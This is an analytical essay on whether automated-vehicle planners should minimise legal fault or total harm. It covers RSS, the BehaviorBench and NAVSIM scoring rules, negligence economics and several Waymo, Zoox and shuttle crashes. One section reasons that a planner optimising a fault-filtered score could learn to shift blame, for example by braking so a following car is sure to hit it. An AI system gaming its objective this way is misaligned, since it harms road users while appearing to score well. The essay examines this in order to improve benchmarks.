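The last row shows the most striking difference, which is that BehaviorBench accepts none of the excuses that RSS allows for hitting a pedestrian. The Santa Monica collision would be the car's fault under BehaviorBench's rules, so developers seeking a good score would have a reason to make the car slow down before the girl appeared. But the collision would count the same at 6 mph as at 19 mph, so the rule gives developers no reason to make an unavoidable impact gentler.

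The rule is also harsh, because pedestrians and cyclists in the simulator replay recorded movements. A person who would have waited for the car may walk straight into it. The same lack of reaction justifies excusing the vehicle when it is hit from behind, but here the collision counts as the vehicle's fault. The rules also leave it unclear what happens if a recorded cyclist rides into a stationary vehicle, since a stationary vehicle is not at fault but any contact with a cyclist counts as its fault. For a benchmark, it still seems better to err on the side of pedestrians and cyclists, who have no car to protect them.

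Most of the other vehicles in BehaviorBench react to traffic around them. In one traffic model, for example, each car adjusts its speed to the car in front. This weakens the original reason for excusing collisions from behind, though the tests also include traffic that replays recorded movements.

The at-fault filter has a limited effect on the overall score. A situation scores zero if the vehicle has an at-fault collision or fails to reach its destination. Since the simulation ends whenever the vehicle collides with anyone, a blameless collision on the way should also score zero. Only the separately reported rate of at-fault collisions excludes blameless ones.

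### What planners learn

In reinforcement learning, a planner tries out actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Distelzweig and colleagues trained planners this way, with copies of the same network controlling all the cars. They tested the planners on at-fault collisions, but the reward they describe penalises any collision, regardless of fault. The penalty is a fixed amount plus 0.1 for each metre per second of the planner's own speed.

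In the simplest version the fixed amount is 0.5, so a vehicle loses 2.5 if it collides at 20 m/s and 0.5 if another car hits it while it is standing still. This penalty is closer to a crude measure of harm than to a measure of blame.

The planners learned to drive among copies of themselves. After 100 billion training steps, the simplest version had almost no at-fault collisions in such traffic. Its collision rate was about ten times higher in traffic controlled by a standard rule-based model, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The formal proofs have a similar limitation, since they rule out collisions only if everyone follows the same rules. The planner, however, had no agreed rules and had only adapted to one kind of driver.

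Another result appears to support Mobileye's warning about timid cars. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a network that could drive in an aggressive, normal or cautious style. The aggressive style collided most often, but the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suggest that the cautious style's hesitation in dense traffic led to dangerous situations.

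This is weak evidence against caution, however, because the normal and cautious styles had the same basic penalty for collisions. The cautious style differed mainly in having to reach its destination more slowly and in giving more weight to comfort and staying in its lane.

Other planners have learned more directly from NAVSIM's score. The winner of its 2024 competition learned to predict the parts of the score for many possible paths, then chose a path using those predictions and a measure of how human each path looked. It did not use reinforcement learning, but the benchmark's definition of fault could still influence every path it chose. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes a planner trained to prefer safer driving and reports its NAVSIM score, but that score would not show whether the planner also avoids collisions that aren't its fault.

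In principle, such a score could train a planner to avoid blame by stopping. In NAVSIM, a vehicle that stays still gets no marks for progress, but it scores 58 if it gets full marks for everything else. In the earlier example, driving on without a collision would score 92. A planner trained only to maximize its average score would therefore stay still if driving on carried more than about a 36% chance of an at-fault collision. That threshold is high, so the score gives little incentive to stop in ordinary traffic. BehaviorBench gives none, because a vehicle that never arrives scores zero.

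Slowing down in front of another car is a more attractive way to avoid blame. Suppose a planner can drive on with a 10% chance of hitting the car ahead, for an average score of 82.5. If it brakes gently instead, its progress falls to 60% but it scores 83.3, even if the car behind is certain to hit it. The planner therefore scores higher by accepting a certain collision than by risking one for which it would be blamed. In NAVSIM, the car behind may be a recording that cannot brake, so this choice could be sensible. On a real road, whether it was sensible would depend on whether the driver behind was paying attention.

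Neither NAVSIM's published results nor the main results of Distelzweig and colleagues include a planner that learned either trick. This is only weak evidence that planners won't learn them. Distelzweig and colleagues penalised all collisions during training, so their planners were not rewarded for shifting the blame, and NAVSIM's score cannot detect a planner that other cars often hit from behind. To test whether the fault filter teaches these tricks, researchers would have to train the same planner with and without it and count every collision in traffic that reacts.

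## Why minimising fault and minimising harm lead to different driving

Keeping a good distance and watching the road prevent collisions of every kind, whoever would have been at fault. A planner that avoids blame will therefore avoid many blameless collisions too. The central argument against fault-based planning concerns the ones that remain:

1. Some collisions are preventable but would not be the vehicle's fault.
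2. A planner that counts only at-fault collisions gains nothing by preventing them.
3. Preventing them costs time or comfort, which the planner does count.
4. So the planner will not prevent them.

Such collisions certainly exist. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a definition of "preventable" that makes no reference to fault. A computer replays the crash with the other road user's movements unchanged, and the crash $\xi$ counts as preventable if

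$$\text{Collision}(\mathcal{C}_{\pi}(\xi)) = 0 \ \text{ for some } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where $\Pi$ contains every way of driving that the vehicle could physically manage, and $\mathcal{C}_{\pi}(\xi)$ is the replay with the vehicle driven in the way $\pi$. The accompanying test tries only one pattern of braking along the vehicle's original path. It misses crashes that only steering could have prevented, so its count is a lower bound.

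This definition is generous because it includes crashes that only a driver who knew the future could have avoided. A planner has to set a speed before it is clear whether anyone will step out, so the argument is easier to judge with probabilities.

### A pedestrian and a one-cent delay

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a crossing at 30 mph with a green light, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The figures in this example are invented. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the chance that the pedestrian steps out and the vehicle kills him is one in a million. Slowing to 20 mph for 50 metres cuts the chance to 0.2 in a million but takes 1.9 seconds longer, which costs about one cent if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. A death counts as a loss of $10 million.

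| | Stay at 30 mph | Slow to 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a death | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of the delay | $0.00 | $0.01 |
| **Total for a planner that counts every death** | **$10.00** | **$2.01** |
| **Total for a planner that counts only at-fault deaths** | **$0.00** | **$0.01** |

Slowing down is worth $8 and costs one cent, but a planner that counts only fault includes just the cent in its calculation, so it does not slow down. It would still not slow down if the chance of killing the pedestrian were one in a thousand.

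Both planners minimise a cost of the form

$$\text{cost} = \text{delay} + H\,(p_F + w\,p_N),$$

where $H$ is the loss from a death, $p_F$ is the chance of an at-fault death and $p_N$ is the chance of one that is not the vehicle's fault. The weight $w$ is 1 for a planner that minimises harm and 0 for one that minimises fault. In this example the planner slows down if $w$ is more than 1/800, so even a slight concern for blameless deaths would be enough.

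Slowing would also be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an at-fault death by more than one in a billion, for instance because somebody with priority might also be about to cross. The claim that the planner "gains nothing" is therefore too strong for many real streets. The argument works best where the rules clear the vehicle of all blame, as RSS does when a pedestrian steps out against the light too late for the vehicle to avoid him.

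*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) uses simplified examples to describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked the rules its planner followed. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and lower rules matter only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. In one example, a vehicle cannot stop for an object in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming car. The rulebook gives avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding those caused by others, so the vehicle stays in its lane and hits the object. In an experiment with slow-moving traffic, the planner took a different path when both kinds of collision ranked equally.

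Censi and colleagues overstate when they write that this example "fully captures" the concept of RSS, since RSS forbids certain actions and does not rank collisions. But their rulebook shows that a planner can put avoiding fault first without ignoring everything else. If collisions caused by others rank second and travel time ranks third, the vehicle will slow for the pedestrian at the crossing.

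The ranking leads to more harm when the planner can avoid one kind of collision only by causing the other. A planner that followed it strictly would hit a child who had run out in front of it if the only alternative was to scrape an empty parked car and be at fault. Another of Censi and colleagues' example rules measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. With that rule at the top, the planner would scrape the car instead.

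### The economics of negligence

Economists have long studied the same problem in human drivers. In the standard model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, an injurer spends $x$ on care. An accident that does harm $h$ then happens with probability $p(x)$, which falls as care increases. The best level of care for society, $x^*$, minimises the combined cost of care and accidents:

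$$x + p(x)\,h.$$

Under negligence law, the injurer pays for the harm only if $x$ is below the level that the court requires, known as due care. An injurer who takes less than due care risks having to pay $h$, while one who takes more spends extra money without reducing their liability, which is already zero. A self-interested injurer therefore takes exactly due care.

In Shavell's model this is a good result, provided that the court sets due care at $x^*$. Drivers then take optimal care, and no court finds anyone negligent. But the standard may be too low. Suppose the law requires 20 mph at the crossing, and slowing further to 15 mph would halve the remaining risk, preventing another dollar of expected harm for another cent of delay. The driver has no financial reason to slow down further.

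US courts often describe negligence with a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A court that knew the figures in the pedestrian example would compare the one-cent cost of slowing down with the $8 of expected harm it would prevent, and find the driver negligent for not slowing down. A planner that minimised legal fault would therefore slow down. The example is an objection to rules such as RSS, which let the vehicle proceed at normal speed, and to courts that misjudge the risk, but not to an ideal law of negligence.

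No real court has such exact figures. Shavell notes that to set due care correctly, a court must know how the probability of an accident changes with care. It also has to leave out of the standard whatever it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. This second problem may be smaller for automated vehicles, because their logs can record what the sensors detected and how the planner responded.

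Even a perfect standard of care leaves a further gap, in how much people drive. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares drivers' incentives under the two rules. While a driver under strict liability pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful, a careful driver under negligence pays nothing, so he has no reason to consider the remaining risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. He may go for a drive "on a mere whim".

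Shavell applied this to taxis. If careful taxi drivers have no liability costs, competition keeps fares below the true cost of a ride, people take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares would rise to cover the injuries and demand would fall. The same reasoning applies to robotaxis and to the routes they take. A planner that ignores blameless collisions would route a car past a school at home time to save a few seconds over a quieter street, however carefully the car then drove.

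US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. That excludes ordinary driving. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that courts should not require the activity to be uncommon.

Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a different test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The court would ask which party was the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning the one best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the answer. That party would bear the loss, and the court would not have to decide how much care was right.

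An adult pedestrian at a red light can prevent the collision by waiting a few seconds, perhaps as easily as the vehicle can. The company that runs the vehicle can be relied on to judge how to avoid a collision, unlike a small child. The company also has data from thousands of similar crossings, which no pedestrian has.

Strict liability has a drawback, because pedestrians who know that somebody else will pay for their injuries have less financial reason to avoid risk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on how careful the driver and the pedestrian are can give both the right incentives about how much to drive or walk. Each would have to bear the full loss, but any compensation the driver pays reduces the pedestrian's loss. He mentions a solution in which drivers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses.

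A planner's objective can have the same effect without anyone paying compensation. Its designers can make it count a pedestrian's death as a $10 million loss even if the company would owe the family nothing. Pedestrians might still step into the road less cautiously once they learned that the cars always slowed for them, but not because they expected to be compensated.

### How the law narrows the gap

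Courts judge care by the circumstances, so they find many drivers negligent whom a fixed rule would excuse. The Scottish driver who passed the school minibus was under the speed limit but still negligent. 39 Essex Chambers' *Vulnerable road users* quotes a judge on motorists who see that a pedestrian is not looking and "takes a chance" on getting past safely. The judge thought a motorist could quite possibly be "very much more to blame than the pedestrian". A planner that detected an inattentive pedestrian and kept its speed because it had priority would be taking the same chance.

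A driver who has priority still has a duty of care. Many US states require drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, including one who should have given way, and to take extra precautions when they see a child.

How the law treats a careless victim also matters. Under contributory negligence, a rule that a few US states still keep, a victim whose carelessness contributed to the accident recovers no damages. A planner that minimised its owner's legal costs in such a state could ignore careless pedestrians almost completely.

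Courts softened the rule with the doctrine of last clear chance, which lets a careless victim recover damages if the defendant had the last opportunity to prevent the harm and failed to take it. The doctrine goes back to *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842. A donkey's owner had tied its front feet together and left it on the highway, where a wagon ran it down. The owner could still recover damages because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care.

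The fifth RSS rule, on avoiding accidents that others would cause, closely resembles this doctrine, and neither does much about a driver who is already going too fast.

Most US states have replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which divides the loss between careless parties, as the Scottish courts did. In the cost formula, this gives blameworthy pedestrians a weight between 0 and 1. The trial judge in the Scottish case put only 10% of the responsibility on the driver. If the owner of the vehicle at the crossing expected to pay 10% of a $10 million loss, slowing down would cost one cent in delay and save 80 cents in expected damages. Damages for a death may be far lower than $10 million, but at a 10% share they would need only to exceed $125,000 to make slowing down worthwhile for the owner.

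Uncertainty about the verdict has a similar effect. If a company thought there was a 1% chance that a court would blame it for hitting the pedestrian and make it pay the full loss, it would also want its vehicle to slow down. The standards Shashua wanted for assigning fault would remove this reason for caution wherever someone else would be at fault under them.

Some countries go further when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. In the Netherlands, according to Cycle Law Scotland's *Report on Strict Liability* (2012), the driver is automatically liable for all the loss if the victim is under 14. If the victim is older, the driver is liable for half, and the other half is divided according to fault. In France, under a 1985 law, a driver escapes liability only if the victim's inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident.

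A report for the British Department for Transport similarly recommended that drivers compensate children they hit, even those who ran out without looking, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Compensation regardless of fault recommendation*. Distelzweig and colleagues adopted a comparable rule for their driving benchmark, counting any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the vehicle's fault.

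One justification for such rules is that road users endanger each other unequally. A car at 30 mph can easily kill a pedestrian, who poses almost no threat to the people inside it. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) described a way of deciding liability that considers how much risk each party imposes on the other and any excuse for imposing it.

Campaigners often use "strict liability" to mean a weaker rule, better called presumed liability, under which the driver pays unless he can prove that the victim was at fault. This rule helps an injured cyclist who cannot remember the crash. It would do less to change an automated vehicle's incentives, because the vehicle's log could often provide that proof. The Dutch rule for children works differently because it protects victims under 14 even if the log shows that they were at fault.

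### Whether liability makes drivers more careful

The evidence does not establish that stricter liability has made Dutch and French roads safer. Cycle Law Scotland, a law firm that campaigns for stricter liability, reports that the death rate for French cyclists fell by 66% after 1990. But it acknowledges that French roads were already getting safer before the 1985 law, and that later governments brought in tougher rules on speeding and drink-driving. The Cycling Embassy of Great Britain points out that Dutch road casualties had started to fall long before the current rule took effect in the 1990s.

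Cycling UK's *What’s the best way to make sure injured cyclists are compensated fairly* supports presumed liability but concedes that the principle's effect on drivers is "impossible to prove one way or the other". Many countries adopted it in the 1920s, before anyone collected the statistics needed for a comparison.

The evidence on the other side is no better. A Scottish Government review compared trends in Scotland, Germany and Italy from 1990 to 2010 and found no clear link between presumed liability and cyclists' safety. But Cycling UK's *Pressure to introduce presumed liability in Scotland* points out that Germany and Italy had introduced their laws decades earlier, so the comparison could not have detected the effect of introducing one.

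Better data exist on the effects of reducing liability. From 1971, some US states adopted "no-fault" insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and the law restricts lawsuits against the other driver. Despite the name, this is nearly the opposite of strict liability, because it makes drivers less liable for the harm they do. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) analysed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the limits on liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%.

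Some earlier studies of the same laws found more deaths, others found no significant effect, and one found fewer. Cohen and Dehejia argue that those studies could not separate the effect of limiting liability from that of compulsory insurance, which many states introduced at the same time. Their own study is decent evidence that liability affects how people drive, but it does not show what would happen if drivers became liable for collisions that were not their fault.

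Companies that operate automated vehicles may respond to liability laws more strongly than human drivers do. The director of the Danish Bicycle Dealers Association told Cycle Law Scotland that neither drivers nor cyclists really take note of these laws. Human drivers also have insurers to pay their claims, and their own safety to think about. A company that pays for its fleet's crashes can calculate what each one costs and change the software in every vehicle. The lack of a proven effect on human drivers is therefore weak evidence about what such a company would do.

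### Adding harm reduction to a fault-based rule

Supporters of RSS can fairly object that developers don't have to build the planner described in the four-step argument. RSS is only a constraint, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented". A developer can build a planner that obeys RSS and also counts every injury in its objective. Such a planner would slow down at the crossing, which RSS allows.

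This reply succeeds as a defence of RSS, because the argument shows only that a planner will drive badly if its objective counts nothing but fault, and RSS does not supply the objective. But the reply does not show that developers will write objectives that account for harm as well. Passengers notice when a car drives slowly, and the pedestrians this protects are not customers. Under negligence law, a company that already meets the standard of care has no financial reason to do more, except to protect its reputation and avoid investigations.

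Legal recognition of RSS could make matters worse. A company whose vehicle followed RSS could still lose a negligence case because the vehicle was going too fast for the circumstances. If courts or regulators accepted compliance with RSS as proof of due care, companies would no longer face that risk and would lose some of their incentive to add anything to the rules. The reply is therefore strongest while RSS remains a minimum that a court can find insufficient.

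### How much caution traffic can bear

Mobileye also replies that general caution severely slows traffic. According to its *Vision Zero*, cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66%. Mobileye prefers to prevent dangerous situations while avoiding "reducing speed without distinction".

This is a good objection to a planner that tries to prevent every collision, whatever else it sacrifices. The rulebook that ranked all collisions above travel time would have this fault, since it would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in risk. A planner could avoid the fault by assigning dollar values to both harm and delay. With the invented values of $10 million for a death and $20 for an hour, it would accept a cent's worth of delay only if this cut the chance of a death by more than one in a billion.

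Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50, the speeds in Mobileye's own example, adds 48 seconds per kilometre, or about 27 cents of one passenger's time. Slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a death over that kilometre by more than 27 in a billion. Slowing down on an empty street would not meet that test, but slowing down for a single pedestrian like the one at the crossing easily would, because it removes a risk of 800 in a billion. The planner could then slow down just for him and speed up again afterwards.

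The planner must also count other people's time. If ten cars, each with one person in it, are following the vehicle, slowing at the crossing costs 11 cents instead of one, which is still far less than $8. The planner should also allow for the chance that slowing causes a rear-end crash or leads an impatient driver to overtake.

The main difficulty is estimating such small probabilities. RSS needs only distances, speeds and a few fixed limits, which an inspector can check. A planner that minimises harm has to estimate whether a pedestrian poses a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion risk, and nobody can verify that estimate from a single journey. Where the benefit outweighs the downside by 800 to one, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the decision. Closer cases are harder, and a simple rule, such as a lower speed near children, may work better there than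 a precise calculation from poor data.

### People who bring the risk on themselves

The philosopher Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives a moral reason to care about fault. He argues that once an accident is inevitable, people responsible for creating the danger should bear more of the risk.

In Kauppinen's main example, three students are racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall into the path of a truck that is too close to stop in time. The driver can miss them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Minimising deaths would mean hitting the man instead of the three students. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the man would die as a result of a risk that the students chose to take.

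He then changes one detail so that three marathon runners, misled by signs, take a wrong turn and jump over a barrier into a road they justifiably believe is closed. They could not have known about the danger, so their claim to protection is as strong as the pedestrian's, and the driver should save the greater number.

The difference between the cases comes from Kauppinen's three conditions for responsibility. The person must have been in a position to know that the action created a real risk, must have had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and must have acted voluntarily. Someone who meets all three conditions is "liable" to bear the risk, which does not mean that they deserve to be hurt.

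Many people would share Kauppinen's verdict on the students, and a planner that only counted deaths would get that case wrong. But his principle about who should be hit applies only when somebody must bear a serious risk. At the crossing, the vehicle can remove most of the danger by slowing down, and the only burden this shifts to anyone else is a delay of 1.9 seconds. Even if the pedestrian is reckless, nothing in Kauppinen's account allows the vehicle to keep its speed, because he starts from the view that drivers should minimise harm and that minor losses do not count against a serious injury. Most of the differences between minimising fault and minimising harm arise well before a collision becomes unavoidable.

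Kauppinen also suggests a practical argument for considering responsibility. If rules for sharing out harm ignored it, people would have less incentive to avoid creating danger. That may be true of some adults, but the risk of being hit already gives people a strong incentive not to run in front of a truck.

Kauppinen does not discuss children who run into the road, but his conditions are easy to apply to them. A four-year-old chasing a ball does not meet the conditions, because she cannot understand the risk. A nine-year-old, like the girl in Santa Monica, knows that cars are dangerous but may not realise that a driver cannot see her behind an SUV, so she has at most a small share of the responsibility. The UK Supreme Court put half the blame on a 13-year-old girl, but under Dutch law she would have borne none of the loss.

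RSS has no equivalent of these conditions, and its assumption that hidden pedestrians will not run out makes no exception for children. A child can therefore bear the full risk of a mistake for which she is not culpable. Kauppinen's principle does not support that result, and his view of passengers counts against it. He argues that even a careful user of a self-driving car has some responsibility for the danger it poses, because he chose to travel in it. If the car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or go into a ravine, Kauppinen thinks it should by default put the greater risk on its user. He suggests it might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of the ravine.

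Kauppinen doubts that current or near-future vehicles could apply his principle, because they cannot tell a reckless runner from a lost one in the moment before a crash. He sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles where they would often meet people. Recognising a child is much easier than judging an adult's state of mind, and a vehicle can do it early enough to slow down. Mistaking a short adult for a child delays the passenger by a couple of seconds.

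## Collisions in which the automated vehicle is stopped or struck

A vehicle that slows down for a child relies on the driver behind to slow down too. Many collisions involving automated vehicles happen because another driver runs into the vehicle, or because two other drivers collide while going around it. Fault rules usually don't blame a vehicle that was standing still, even if it might have been able to help prevent the collision.

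### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a delivery lorry hit a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the shuttle had seven passengers and an attendant on board, and it had no steering wheel or pedals. The lorry was reversing into an alley ahead of the shuttle, whose sensors detected it at 45 metres. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, the distance its software kept from any obstacle. The lorry kept moving, and 11 seconds later its right front tyre hit the front of the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

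Police cited the lorry driver for reversing into an exit-only alley. The shuttle would also be blameless under Nvidia's Safety Force Field, which always allows a vehicle to stand still.

But the lorry took 11 seconds to cover the last 3 metres, an average of about 0.3 m/s, or roughly a fifth of walking pace. If the road behind was clear, the shuttle could have avoided the lorry by reversing slowly. A horn might also have worked. The lorry driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left and waited for a pedestrian to leave the alley, and he hit the shuttle just as he turned his attention back to the right. Sounding the horn a few seconds earlier would probably have made him look, and at that speed he could have stopped almost at once.

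As the shuttle came to a stop, the attendant pressed an emergency button, which switched off the motor and applied the brakes. He needed a hand-held controller to sound the horn or drive the shuttle manually, but it was in a storage compartment. He and the passengers waved at the lorry driver instead. He told investigators that he had considered taking manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The operator, Keolis, confirmed that this was its policy.

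The NTSB does not assign fault, but it determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that the attendant contributed by not being in a position to take manual control. Keolis then told attendants to keep the controller within reach on every trip.

The shuttle could also have stopped further back. Three metres may be enough for a parked car, but a lorry manoeuvring into an alley needs more room. The shuttle had to wait for the lorry anyway, so stopping 10 metres away would hardly have delayed its passengers.

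The fifth RSS rule partly covers this case. If the lorry carried on as before, it would hit the stationary shuttle, so the rule would require the shuttle to back away if it could do so without endangering anyone else. The rule would not require the shuttle to sound its horn, because RSS governs only how a vehicle moves.

### The stop on US 101

On a rainy morning in October 2025, a driverless Waymo carrying a passenger drove up a ramp onto US 101, a motorway through San Francisco. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026) attributes this to a routing error and explains that Waymo had not cleared that car for motorways.

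Waymo described what happened next in a report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car drove about 30 metres along the right-hand lane and stopped where there was no hard shoulder. Two buses and two cars came up the ramp and passed it safely. After the Waymo had been stopped for 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV moved out to pass it and hit a pickup in the next lane. The pickup lost control, broke through the barrier at the side of the bridge and fell to the road below. Understanding AI reports that the pickup fell more than 15 feet and that two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

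The motorway entrance had a stop sign. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s² reaches only about 25 mph after 30 metres, so drivers coming off the ramp had to join motorway traffic at city speed in the rain. Four drivers managed to do this before a fifth failed.

Under RSS, the SUV would be responsible if it moved into the pickup's lane without leaving a safe distance. The Waymo cannot be responsible because it was not part of the collision. This is a real example of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's objection that RSS lets a car facilitate accidents between others. Ignoring fault would not be enough to fix the problem, because a planner that gave full weight to every collision involving its own car would still not count this one.

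The Waymo could have prevented the collision by staying off the ramp. Once on the motorway, it might have done better to continue to the next exit. After the crash its passenger got out, and the car continued along US 101 in autonomous mode, so it was physically able to move. It is less clear whether its software could have handled motorway traffic safely. According to Waymo's report, the car was within the conditions it was designed for, which is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's account.

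Other Waymos have stopped in similarly bad places. A passenger in Miami wrote in March 2026 that a Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a motorway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while several cars swerved round it, though nobody crashed.

The problem grows when many vehicles run the same software, because they can block junctions all over a city at the same time, while a confused human driver blocks only one. Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymos stopped when a power cut in San Francisco that December put out traffic lights. Some stood in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve to avoid them.

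### The Denver collision

On 27 August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue in Denver, near a junction with no stop sign, traffic light or marked crossing. CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that Mark Kibler, in a van behind it, stopped without hitting it. He honked, and other cars began to go round it. Seconds later Alfredo Arrieta drove into the back of the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both men had minor injuries.

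Police cited Arrieta for following too closely, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). Both drivers blamed the Waymo. "It just stopped," Kibler said, insisting that there was no traffic and nobody crossing. Waymo responded that its car had slowed steadily and stopped for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who later crossed. Both accounts could be honest, since a driver in a van might easily overlook somebody standing on the pavement.

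Whatever the reason for the stop, the Waymo did not brake too sharply for the driver directly behind it. Arrieta hit a van that had already stopped. He said, "I look up, and my airbags are going off," which suggests that he was not watching the road. The Waymo may have contributed by being stopped where drivers did not expect it, but an attentive driver should have been able to avoid the collision.

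The case also complicates the argument for slowing down near pedestrians. If Waymo's account is correct, its car stopped for a person at the kerb when a planner focused on fault would not have, and two people behind it were hurt. The car might have slowed to a crawl and stopped only if the pedestrian moved, keeping the traffic behind it moving. Without the car's recordings, it is impossible to judge whether that would have been safer.

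### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's federal reports from 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026 and found 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
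| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Other vehicles collided without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Of the 48 vehicles hit from behind, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or a red light. A vehicle in that position can do little, except perhaps pull forward if it detects the danger and has room. Another 13 were moving, six were giving way, four had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger, and one was in a line of stopped cars that a speeding driver hit.

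The reviewers thought Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes. This seems right for cars waiting at red lights. It is less certain for the 23 cars that were moving, giving way or stopping for passengers, because how they braked or where they stopped could have mattered. Nobody replayed these crashes with the Waymo car driving differently, and the reports came from Waymo.

When the reviewers suspected that Waymo had made a mistake, it was usually too much caution. In one crash, a Waymo stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another driver hit it from behind. In another, a Waymo set off, then stopped and put on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The reviewers counted the Phoenix and Santa Monica collisions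 among the four unclear cases.

The third unclear case involved a cyclist in Palo Alto who rode into a crossing against a red light. A Waymo turning right stopped in the crossing to let the cyclist pass, and the cyclist hit its side. Fault rules that excuse stationary vehicles would excuse the Waymo because it had stopped, although the cyclist might have missed it if it had kept moving.

At least one Waymo was stopped in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether stopping there was legal, or whether a taxi would have done the same. The answers can differ because taxis often stop illegally and other drivers expect them to.

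A vehicle also has to decide when to move again after a crash. In the last unclear case, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a Waymo competitor, had made the opposite mistake. After another vehicle threw a woman into its path, it stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A rule to stay still after a crash would have prevented the dragging but would not have helped the teenager.

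### Braking that following drivers do not expect

Drivers learn how hard the car in front is likely to brake by following other people. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly or harder than people do could crash twice as often as human drivers without ever being at fault, according to Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. Koopman asks whether the extra injured people would "somehow not count" and whether anyone would want to ride in such a vehicle.

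Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 15 metres apart. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Robotaxi's braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | The gap never falls below 12 m |
| 6 m/s² | The cars stop with their bumpers just touching |
| 8 m/s² | The driver behind hits the robotaxi at 7.5 m/s (17 mph) |

Braking at 8 m/s² is worth the risk if a child has run out, but if the robotaxi has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the braking causes a needless 17 mph collision. Under the assumptions in the earlier examples, the RSS safe distance at this speed is 25.7 metres, so the driver behind is too close and is responsible. The robotaxi is not responsible, even if it braked unnecessarily, because it stayed within its limit of 8 m/s².

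In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two rear-end collisions that, according to Claims Journal (2025), injured motorcyclists. Zoox described to NHTSA a motorcyclist who came up quickly behind one of its vehicles and moved across the lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard". A cyclist in or near a crossing could also trigger the hard braking.

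NHTSA had counted four crashes and three injuries by the time it closed the investigation. Zoox recalled the software on all 258 of its vehicles in March 2025, having already updated it. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), unexpected hard braking "can increase the risk of a crash". Ontario's insurers would normally put all the fault for such a collision on the rider behind. NHTSA still treated the braking as a defect, so Zoox had to fix it regardless of who was at fault.

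A planner can reduce this risk without giving up emergency braking. It can leave a longer gap in front, so that it seldom needs to brake hard, and it can adjust how gently it slows down to how close the driver behind is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, also suggest moving forward or changing lanes when somebody approaches too fast from behind and there is room.

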